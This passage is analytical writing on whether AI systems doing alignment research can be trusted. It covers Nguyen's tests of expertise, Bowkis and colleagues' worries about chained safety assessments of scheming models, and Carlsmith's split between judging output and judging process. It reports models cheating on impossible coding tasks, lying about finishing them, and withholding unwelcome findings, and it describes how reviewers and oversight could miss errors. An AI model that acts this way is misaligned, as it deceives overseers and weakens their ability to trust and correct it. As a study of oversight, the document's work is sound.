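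In the last example, a friend with a good eye for art points out details that a person had missed and then sees are important. An AI could do the same for a researcher. Suppose it reviews her experiment and notices that a file is called "scheming_test.py". Bowkis and colleagues use this name to illustrate a mistake that a research agent might make, because the model under test could read it and realise that it is being tested. The researcher would see at once why the name matters, and she could rename the file and repeat the experiment. If the result changed, the AI would have found a real problem, even if it tends to tell her what she wants to hear.

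This test works well when an experiment can confirm that the overlooked detail matters. It is weaker for conceptual points, where the researcher has only her own sense that a consideration is important. It also doesn't reveal what the AI leaves out. Nguyen notes that people draw conclusions from silence. For example, we know that no meteor hit a major city yesterday because somebody would have told us. An AI's silence is reassuring only if it would have reported a problem had it found one, and a system trained on approval might avoid raising a problem that would embarrass its reviewers. The officer could plant two sets of flaws in papers, one that the reviewing school would be glad to hear about and another that would undermine the school's programme. If the AI reported 80% of the welcome flaws and 40% of the unwelcome ones, she would know not to rely on its silence.

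In all three of Nguyen's examples, the person starts from some agreement but still uses his own judgement to recognise the better argument or the important detail. So theorists and interpretability researchers could give AIs the same tests and disagree about which ones passed.

### When AI systems judge the next AI system

An AI credited as an alignment expert might eventually help decide whether its own successor is safe. Bowkis and colleagues describe a programme in which people and copies of one AI study how to align the next, more capable one. The programme produces an "overall safety assessment", an estimate of the probability that the next AI is not scheming, that is, not strategically pursuing a hidden goal. If that probability is high enough, the company puts the new AI to work, and it helps assess the one after that. If each assessment had an independent 5% chance of being badly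 wrong, the chance of at least one such mistake in ten generations would be about 40%.

Bowkis and colleagues worry that the programme could fail because honest research looks convincing but is wrong. They set aside the possibilities that the AI sabotages the programme, or that nobody finds a way to align the next system and everyone knows it. Honest research could mislead because individual papers contain errors, or because people badly combine papers that are all correct within their stated uncertainty.

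To illustrate the second, suppose ten papers each report a reassuring result from a test of the next AI. Each test has an 80% chance of a reassuring result if the AI is not scheming and a 40% chance if it is. If the tests were independent, each result would double the odds that the AI is not scheming, and all ten would multiply them by 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024. Starting from even odds, the chance that it is scheming would fall to about one in a thousand.

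Now suppose all ten tests assume the same theory of how AI systems behave, and the theory has a 10% chance of being wrong. If it is wrong, a scheming AI passes each test as easily as a harmless one. The ten results then multiply the odds by only

$$\frac{0.8^{10}}{0.9 \times 0.4^{10} + 0.1 \times 0.8^{10}} \approx 9.9$$

and the chance that the AI is scheming is about one in eleven. Further papers based on the same theory could never raise the factor above 10. Every paper might be accurate about what it measured, and a reader who treated them as independent would still underestimate the danger almost a hundredfold.

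Research papers can share assumptions that nobody has noticed, and the connections between them can change suddenly. For example, if a new AI learned to influence its own training, every paper that had ruled this out would become unreliable at once. A company could keep the connections simple by basing its assessment on a few key papers, but then it would depend on whoever chose them, and that might be the AI.

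Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why errors in automated research may be harder to spot than errors in human research. They support these mainly by argument, but they cite Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt's 2012 review of automation bias (people's tendency to rely too much on automated advice) for the effect of volume. Experiments described earlier are also relevant to two of the other reasons.

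| Reason | Why reviewers might miss errors | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Optimisation pressure | Training rewards work that looks right to people, so the errors that remain are ones people overlook | Argued; in debate research, a solver trained without a critic gained reward while losing accuracy |
| Alien mistakes | AI systems make errors that people would not make and do not look for | Argued from examples |
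| More correlated research | Copies of one AI share their training and much of their outlook | Argued; different models often give the same wrong answers to test questions |
| Research volume | Reviewers have more to read, and connections between papers are harder to trace | Argued; data on automation bias |
| Arguments people cannot follow | Solutions for superintelligence may use concepts that people do not have | Argued only |

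The paper's most striking figures are the rates at which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on impossible programming tasks and GPT-5.5 lied about finishing them. These rates show that current models make serious errors, but not that reviewers miss those errors. Bowkis and colleagues say that many of them are relatively easy to catch at present. Nobody seems to have measured whether reviewers find fewer errors in AI-written alignment papers than in human-written ones.

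In one of the proposed exercises, one team would have AI agents hide errors in a collection of papers, and another team would use other agents to help find them. This would be useful, but errors planted on purpose may differ from errors that result from training, so the officer would also want to see the same reviewers check human papers with known mistakes.

Critics could object that human alignment research has the same faults, since people also write to please reviewers, learn their assumptions from the same teachers and publish more than anyone can read. Bowkis and colleagues accept that human research contains undetected errors, and claim only that automation will probably make them harder to find. Their case seems strongest on correlation and volume, because a thousand copies of one model have the same training and can write more than any team of reviewers can read. The argument about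 concepts that people do not have is more speculative, but if AIs did use such concepts, careful reviewing would not help.

The reply does show that the officer should compare automated research with what people could do in the time available, not with perfect research. If a company is going to release its next system in six months, human researchers may produce only a few dozen papers and miss something that AI agents would find. That is a good reason to let AI agents do research, but not to accept the probability they calculate at the end.

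### Judging the work and judging where it came from

Carlsmith distinguishes between evaluating research by its output and evaluating it by the process that produced it. With a string theory textbook, for example, you can read it and try to follow its claims, or you can look at who wrote it and how carefully other physicists reviewed it. Most of the evidence the officer has used so far, including credentials, interests and track records, concerns the process.

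People usually judge work by both its content and what they know about whoever produced it. In Carlsmith's example, a detective believes Bob's alibi partly because it is detailed and consistent, and partly because she doubts that Bob could invent such a story. If Bob were superintelligent, he could, and the same alibi would be much weaker evidence. Similarly, an employer who reviews code may catch innocent mistakes but miss faults the programmer hid on purpose, so she also needs to know whether the programmer is trying to deceive her.

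Reviewers who are good enough for human research may not be good enough for AI research. When colleagues read a theorist's proof, they already have reason to think he wants it to be correct. They have less reason to think this about a model that was rewarded in training for pleasing reviewers. An identical paper can therefore deserve less trust when an AI wrote it, because of what the reader knows about the process rather than because of prejudice.

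The distinction also partly answers Bowkis and colleagues. Where people cannot judge an AI's output, they might still learn how it behaves in thousands of situations they can judge, or use interpretability tools to check whether it is trying to deceive them. Carlsmith also mentions training an AI to imitate a particular top researcher so closely that people could trust it wherever they would trust the researcher. He thinks it is an open question whether this would work. If it did, the AI would earn credit by one person's standards, and members of a rival school would trust the AI no more than they trust that person.

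Evidence about the process is most useful against deliberate deception and less useful against honest mistakes, which are what Bowkis and colleagues worry about. An AI could sincerely try to do good research and still have learned a false standard from the people who trained it. Examining the process would then confirm their fear, because everyone would know that the training had rewarded approval.

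Carlsmith is somewhat reassured that companies will put a lot of effort into this problem, because they need to solve it to automate other kinds of work too. But he points out that mistakes in that work often do less harm, and that companies might solve the problem only after AI systems have become much more powerful.

### Checking claims instead of crediting experts

Perhaps the officer does not need to credit anybody. People can accept a computer-checked proof without deciding whether the AI that wrote it is an expert mathematician. If researchers could break alignment down into claims that someone can check separately, it would not matter who made the claims, and the schools could stop arguing about who the experts are.

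This position is right for the clearly defined parts of the work. It also underlies several proposals for supervising advanced AI, including debate, in which the judge may have to settle only one disputed step of a long argument.

Bowkis and colleagues point out that when a problem is broken into smaller claims, some of those claims will still need judgement, such as how well the results of an experiment on today's models apply to a far more capable system. Breaking up the problem still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but they consider it an open question how often this is true in alignment. Carlsmith doubts, for instance, that a huge team of ordinary online workers could assess new research in string theory, even if someone divided it into small tasks.

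The other limit is that somebody must combine the parts into an overall assessment. If an assessment needs 50 claims to be true, and each has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that all 50 are true is only about 61%. If the claims share an assumption, the calculation is harder, and existing methods of supervision have no good way to do it. Checking each claim also does not show whether the list is complete, since all 50 might be true and still leave out an important danger.

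Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, explains that most philosophers of science think researchers need to trust each other, because they cannot check everything, and that such trust is possible only between people who can be held accountable. If this is right, an AI can supply and check claims, but a person has to vouch for the assessment as a whole.

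The officer could therefore pay for Alder to check code, search for overlooked details and test 49 of the 50 claims without calling it an alignment expert. If the last claim is that the other 49 are enough to show that a superintelligent system is safe, she will need someone's judgement, and the three schools would recommend different people.
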